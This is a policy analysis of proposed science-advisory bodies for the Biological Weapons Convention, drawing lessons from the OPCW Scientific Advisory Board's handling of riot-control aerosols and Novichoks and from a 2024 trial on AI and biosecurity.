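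Someone in the Review Group might be able to raise the new technique sooner, at the group's next regular meeting, if the rule that lets members add agenda items is kept. The October draft schedules that meeting within 90 days of the yearly meeting, which would be by March 2029. But the Review Group would have only four days for all its topics, and the August wording on additional topics may rule out adding the technique.

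### A trial of the hybrid model

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 scientific academies, has tested how a large open body might pass a question to a smaller one. The Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the exercise, which dealt with the effects of artificial intelligence on biosecurity and international cooperation. In November 2023 the organisers held an online meeting modelled on the open body to sharpen the questions for a smaller group of specialists. In February 2024, 38 participants from 32 countries met for two days in Trieste, with 20 observers online.

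The questions did not get much more specific. In Trieste, two discussion groups each considered how artificial intelligence might help or harm cooperation and security. They raised many of the same issues as the November meeting, with the same variety of views. The report attributes this to the breadth and complexity of the subject, but the questions probably contributed. Two groups asked how artificial intelligence might affect security will produce much the same list. The OPCW's question about riot control agents was much easier to finish answering, because the Board had a list of chemicals and had to decide which ones belonged on it.

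Participants' answers depended heavily on what a question left out. For example, they suggested that artificial intelligence could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but also that it could widen it. According to the report, the suggestion that it could narrow the gap came from a discussion that had not considered the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools.

In Trieste, after three expert briefings, participants did identify one narrower topic, the use of artificial intelligence to design proteins. They considered it immediately relevant to the BWC because someone could use it to design toxins or infectious proteins. They thought a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and specialists in artificial intelligence could usefully study it further. It therefore took two meetings, more than three months apart, to find a question fit for a third group.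 A BWC mechanism could save time by assigning someone to write a precise question before the Review Group meets. The trial had a "Science Advisor", Jonathan Forman, who had worked at the OPCW, but the October 2025 draft includes no such post.

The organisers considered the trial a success, and it showed that scientists from very different countries can discuss a sensitive subject and agree on a record of what they said. But the trial was easier than the work of an actual advisory body, because both meetings were by invitation, the organisers chose the topic, and the participants did not try to write recommendations. The small meeting was also 50% larger than the proposed Reporting Committee.

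The trial also provided unplanned evidence of how soon scientific advice may need revisiting. The participants in Trieste noted that protein design tools did not yet scale up to anything as complex as a virus. CBW Events reports that Meyer opened the Working Group's session in August 2026 by citing recent reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The two kinds of tool may differ, but a committee that had accepted the limit noted in Trieste in early 2024 would have needed to revisit it within two and a half years, about half the time between Review Conferences.

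### Staff and money

The BWC's four-person support unit would have to find the experts, book the rooms, draft the papers and chase late contributions. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the unit's original job as providing administrative support for meetings, helping states implement the treaty, recruiting new member states and handling exchanges of information. In February 2026 delegates agreed on a paragraph about expanding the unit but left the number of new staff blank.

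The three extra posts in the October 2025 draft would be a large increase, and if one went to a scientist, the unit could help turn governments' concerns into workable questions. The staff would still have a lot to do, because under the draft the unit would support the Review Group, the Reporting Committee and every temporary group, and arrange interpretation in six languages for the two standing bodies. The Board's secretary, by contrast, can draw on colleagues with a laboratory, an equipment store and long experience of inspections.

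The OPCW's groups also have more time to meet than the BWC's bodies would. In 2025 the OPCW's group on artificial intelligence met for nine days, and its group on chemical forensics met as well. The BWC's two standing bodies would share ten days a year.

The draft includes some protection against funding shortages. States would approve cost estimates for five years at a time, with a 5 per cent contingency, and would aim for a reserve large enough to cover a full year. But contributions to the reserve would be voluntary, and states would have to approve any unplanned spending from the contingency. A temporary group on an unexpected subject would need that approval, so the dispute about who may make decisions between Review Conferences would recur when the group needed funding.

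Voluntary contributions could get around this, as they seem to at the OPCW, but they would give donors considerable influence over what the experts study. Because regions are split over cooperation, mostly Western donors may fund a group on the risks of virus design sooner than one on sharing vaccine technology, even if states have approved both.

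## Reporting the advice and getting it used

The Scientific Advisory Board writes its session reports quickly. When it met online on 3 and 4 March 2021, the secretary asked at the start for volunteers to draft the report, which is dated 4 March. The OPCW distributed it on 19 May. Besides session reports and its working groups' studies, the Board writes a survey for each Review Conference, which takes far longer.

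### The 2018 survey

The Board spent much of five years preparing its survey for the 2018 Review Conference. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), the survey drew on 453 presentations and on 27 meetings and workshops with 289 participants from 58 countries. The European Union paid for four of the workshops, which covered chemical forensics, medical treatment, emerging technologies and trends in chemical production. The two standing bodies proposed for the BWC would hold 15 regular meetings over the same period, not counting those of any temporary groups.

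Governments also need time to read such a survey and decide what they think of it. The Board gave them far more time in 2018 than it had in 2003:

| Review Conference | Date of the Board's survey | Opening of the conference | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23 April 2003 | 28 April 2003 | Five days |
| Second | 28 February 2008 | 7 April 2008 | Under six weeks |
| Third | 29 October 2012 | 8 April 2013 | Over five months |
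| Fourth | 30 April 2018 | 21 November 2018 | Nearly seven months |
| Fifth | February 2023 | 15 May 2023 | About three months |

The OPCW explained the survey in the months before the 2018 conference. It condensed the recommendations into a quick reference guide, and in July the Board's secretary, Jonathan Forman, presented them to delegates who deal with industry. His slides are in *Scientific Advisory Board Recommendations to the Fourth Review Conference* (Forman, 2018). The OPCW also ran a programme called Science for Diplomats, according to its leaflet on science advice (OPCW, 2018).

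The survey contained 41 paragraphs of recommendations. Many concerned the Secretariat's own work, such as training its inspectors, making better use of satellite images and storing inspection reports in searchable form. Others required action by the states. For example, the Board suggested reviewing the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states have to declare and inspectors check, because chemistry had changed a great deal in the 25 years since negotiators drew them up.

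The Director-General replied within five weeks. The OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2018) shows how much what happens to a recommendation depends on who has to act on it. He had already told the Secretariat's units to work out proposals where the Secretariat could act alone. But he could only draw attention to the Board's suggestion on the schedules, since the treaty allows only states to propose changes to them.

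Some of the advice that needed action by states had gone unimplemented for years. The CWC requires factories to declare certain chemicals "produced by synthesis", and governments disagree about whether this includes chemicals made by living cells. The Board told the 2013 Review Conference that any production process should count, and repeated this in 2018. In between, delegates discussed the question at length and the Secretariat surveyed governments, but countries still differed in what they declared. The Director-General also listed three recommendations on inspecting chemical plants that had not been acted on, although he had pointed them out to states in 2015.

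A government can also adopt advice on its own. In 2016 the Board advised that versions of a scheduled chemical containing different isotopes should count as scheduled too. The United Kingdom put this into its guidance for companies without waiting for a collective decision.

### Two conferences without a final document

The 2018 Review Conference ended without an agreed final document, and so did the next one, in May 2023. Disputes over the use of chemical weapons in Syria played a large part both times. The states therefore twice lost the chance to endorse the Board's recommendations together, or to reject them openly.

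The 2018 conference's failure to agree on a final document probably harmed some recommendations more than others. The Secretariat could train inspectors and add chemicals to its database without one, and the Director-General had started this work months before the conference opened. Recommendations on schedules and declarations suffered more because they needed collective agreement. But the plant inspection proposals had already been stalled for three years, so they might not have advanced even if the conference had succeeded.

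It is also hard to trace what happened to each recommendation. In September 2014 the OPCW issued a note on the follow-up to the scientific recommendations to the 2013 conference. The OPCW's list of Board documents includes no similar note for 2018, but the list is incomplete and omits even the 2023 survey.

The Board had planned to make that 2023 survey narrower than the 2018 version. Stromšíková of the OPCW told the Board in March 2021 that the 2018 survey had been extremely comprehensive, and she supported its wish to concentrate on a few areas. The Board also planned to hold topical workshops directly after its June 2022 session instead of relying on stand-alone workshops around the world, according to the OPCW (2022) report of that session. It was still finalising the text in late September. A shorter list of priorities should be easier for diplomats to use, but nobody can say whether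 it was, because the 2023 conference failed.

### Chemicals that act on the brain

In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which act on the central nervous system. More than 120 hostages died. The CWC bans toxic chemicals as weapons but permits their use for law enforcement, and states disagreed about whether this exception allowed police to spray such drugs. Spraying them is dangerous because nobody can control how much each person in a crowded room inhales, and a dose that sedates one person may kill another.

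The Board considered the subject repeatedly between 2003 and 2017, and in November 2017 its chair presented the accumulated advice to states at a side event. In April 2018 the Board wrote that technical discussions "remain exhausted" and that it saw "no value in revisiting this topic", because the scientific facts had not changed since it first considered them. It recommended that the Secretariat prepare to investigate any alleged use, for instance by collecting the data that laboratories need to identify the drugs.

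The Director-General supported the laboratory work. In his reply, however, he wrote "exhaustive" in place of "exhausted", which made a refusal to continue read more like praise for thoroughness. He also encouraged states to read the advice before discussing the matter further.

The Board was right that the remaining question was not scientific, since only the parties can settle what they meant by "law enforcement". The Executive Council took up the issue again in March 2021. On 1 December the Conference decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

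Eighteen years had passed since the Board first considered the subject. Its advice gave supporters of the decision a firm technical basis, but that advice had been available for years without leading to a decision. The decision came when enough governments were prepared to force a vote. The CWC allows a vote when consensus fails, whereas under the BWC's practice of consensus any one of the ten opponents could have blocked the decision.

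### Novichok nerve agents

The Board's advice on Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret, failed for a different reason. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, spoke about them publicly in the 1990s and later published what he said were their structures. In its October 2012 survey for the Third Review Conference, the Board mentioned a former Soviet scientist's account but said that it had too little information to comment on the existence or properties of Novichoks.

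In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. In April the OPCW confirmed the British identification of the chemical. On 2 May, according to the OPCW's list of documents, the Director-General asked states for information on new types of nerve agents. The list includes no earlier request of this kind.

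The Board's caution was scientifically reasonable, since it had no independent data, and a guess could have been wrong or drawn attention to a weapon. But "insufficient information" seemed to settle the matter when it should have led to further inquiry. States knew that the experts could not assess a possible class of weapons, and some of them may have held the missing data, but the Board could not make them share it.

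The treaty already banned Novichoks as weapons, because its definition covers any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, but they were not on the schedules. In November 2019 the Conference added them by consensus, after proposals from Russia and from a group of Western states. This came about 19 months after the Board suggested reviewing the schedules, compared with 18 years for aerosols. The advice probably doesn't deserve the credit, though, since the Director-General himself linked the suggestion to the Salisbury case.

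The Board's work was still useful as a record. In a UNIDIR study of how Novichoks were added to the schedules, Kelle (2022) drew on the Board's reports and called them a unique account of how the OPCW evolved. Reliable data on these agents remained scarce even after the listing. In March 2021 Board member Zrinka Kovarik told her colleagues that researchers had published very little on how toxic the agents are or how the body processes them.

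A BWC committee would face the same difficulty with any secret biological programme. Its members could read the literature and talk to laboratory staff, but the government running the programme would have no reason to help them.

### Annual reports and a five-year compilation

The BWC's negotiators have also looked to the Board as a model for reporting. On 22 August 2025 Meyer showed delegates a graphic of the new mechanism's reporting powers, which he had based on similar features of the Board. According to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), delegates then discussed what "consensus" would mean for the reports but reached no firm conclusion.

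States parties also disagreed about who should receive the advice and when. Some wanted reports every year, so that governments could respond while a development was still new. Others wanted only the Review Conference, held every five years, to consider them. In August 2026, a small group coordinated by Pakistan worked out a compromise of annual reports and a five-year compilation.

This gives each side part of what it wanted. Governments would get the reports every year and could act on them at home, as the United Kingdom did with the advice on isotopes. But the text that delegates accepted does not require any meeting to discuss the reports, so a collective response might have to wait for the Review Conference.

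The compilation could also be much less useful than the Board's survey. If it only combines five annual reports, delegates in 2032 would read some findings from 2028 that later research had made outdated. The Board reviews the whole period and decides what matters now. BWC experts could do the same if someone gave them the task and the time, and they should finish several months before the conference opens.

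The contents of the reports are less settled than the dates. CBW Events noted that in February 2026 some delegates spoke of "substantive" reports and others of "factual" ones, without defining either term. "Substantive" seemed to mean a report with conclusions and recommendations, and "factual" a shorter summary of the discussion, including differing views. A factual report would be easier to agree on, but it could leave a small foreign ministry to work out for itself whether a new technique was dangerous.

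### Two meanings of consensus

Scientists usually use "consensus" to mean that most experts in a field broadly agree, while diplomats use it to mean that nobody in the room actively objects. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) noted this difference when delegates were discussing the mechanism's outputs. If 24 of a committee's 25 members accepted a finding and one rejected it, scientists would normally report it and mention the disagreement, but under the diplomatic rule the committee could not report it at all.

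Agreement becomes harder as the group grows. Suppose each expert has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is then 22 per cent in a committee of 25 and 63 per cent in a Review Group of 100. Real objections are not independent, since allied governments may coordinate, but a large body would still have trouble agreeing on anything specific.

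In February 2026 some delegations called for consensus reports from the mechanism, but many of them accepted that such a report could include all the experts' differing views, in the form "some say this, some say that". The experts would then need to agree only that the report described their views fairly. Meyer and others recognised that a scientific judgement differs from a political one.

This seems the best solution on offer, but a report that presents two views also needs to give the number of experts who hold each and their evidence. Otherwise, a lone dissenter would seem to represent half the committee, and a government could quote whichever view it preferred.

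The case for tighter state control is often given too little weight. The BWC has no Director-General to put a finding in context, so a statement that some technique was dangerous would come straight from a treaty body. Exporting countries might cite it when refusing to sell equipment, and the importing countries would have had little say in the wording. Governments also have to pay for and carry out whatever follows, and they will find it harder to disown a conclusion they have all accepted.

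Outvoting opponents also has a drawback. Russia opposed the 2021 decision on aerosols, and its forces' use of an aerosolised chemical had helped start the argument. Delegations that defend consensus in Geneva can reasonably say that a rule works best when the countries it most concerns have agreed to it.

These are good reasons for states to control their own decisions but weaker reasons for them to control the experts' findings, because a government can refuse to act on a finding it dislikes. Requiring consensus can also hurt the countries that defend it. CBW Events records that the United States halted the earlier protocol negotiations in 2001 by withholding its agreement, although several delegations wanted to continue.

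In December 2025, at Canada's suggestion, Meyer tried a middle way in the negotiations by starting to set aside any amendment that only one delegation supported. He told delegates that "consensus here is not a veto". A similar rule for expert reports would let a single member record a dissent without removing the disputed sentence. But the dispute over consensus in the new bodies was still unresolved when the August 2026 session ended.

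### More than a question and an answer

Richard Guthrie of CBW Events warns against fixing the reporting rules too tightly in advance, because the wording of a question shapes the answer and experts may know something important that officials did not think to ask about. The whole process can fail if the experts have no way to pass this on. Guthrie thinks many delegates misunderstand how advice works, and that people who have never used scientific advice picture a simple sequence in which officials ask a question, experts answer it and officials act.

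The Board's history supports him, even though its formal procedure looks much like question and answer. On aerosols, the experts had to tell states that they were asking the wrong people. On Novichoks, the experts raised a possible danger, and the useful next step was to ask governments for data. A BWC committee should be able to do both, so its members need to be able to use their reports to give warnings no one requested and to say plainly what they could not find out.

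Guthrie blames part of the misunderstanding on staff turnover. Before the 2022 Review Conference, several people and organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice operates. By February 2026, he estimated, perhaps only a handful of the delegates had received this training, because the rest of those trained had moved to other posts. This is one observer's impression, but he has reported on these meetings since 2006, and diplomats routinely rotate between posts. Turnover would affect a new mechanism just as much, since a diplomat who had learned to use its first annual report might be gone before the third.

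Teaching therefore has to continue after the negotiations end. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reported in September that UNIDIR has held new dialogues on science and the BWC. Guthrie also suggested an easier remedy, which is that delegates already in Geneva could ask colleagues at home which scientific advice had recently been most useful to their governments.
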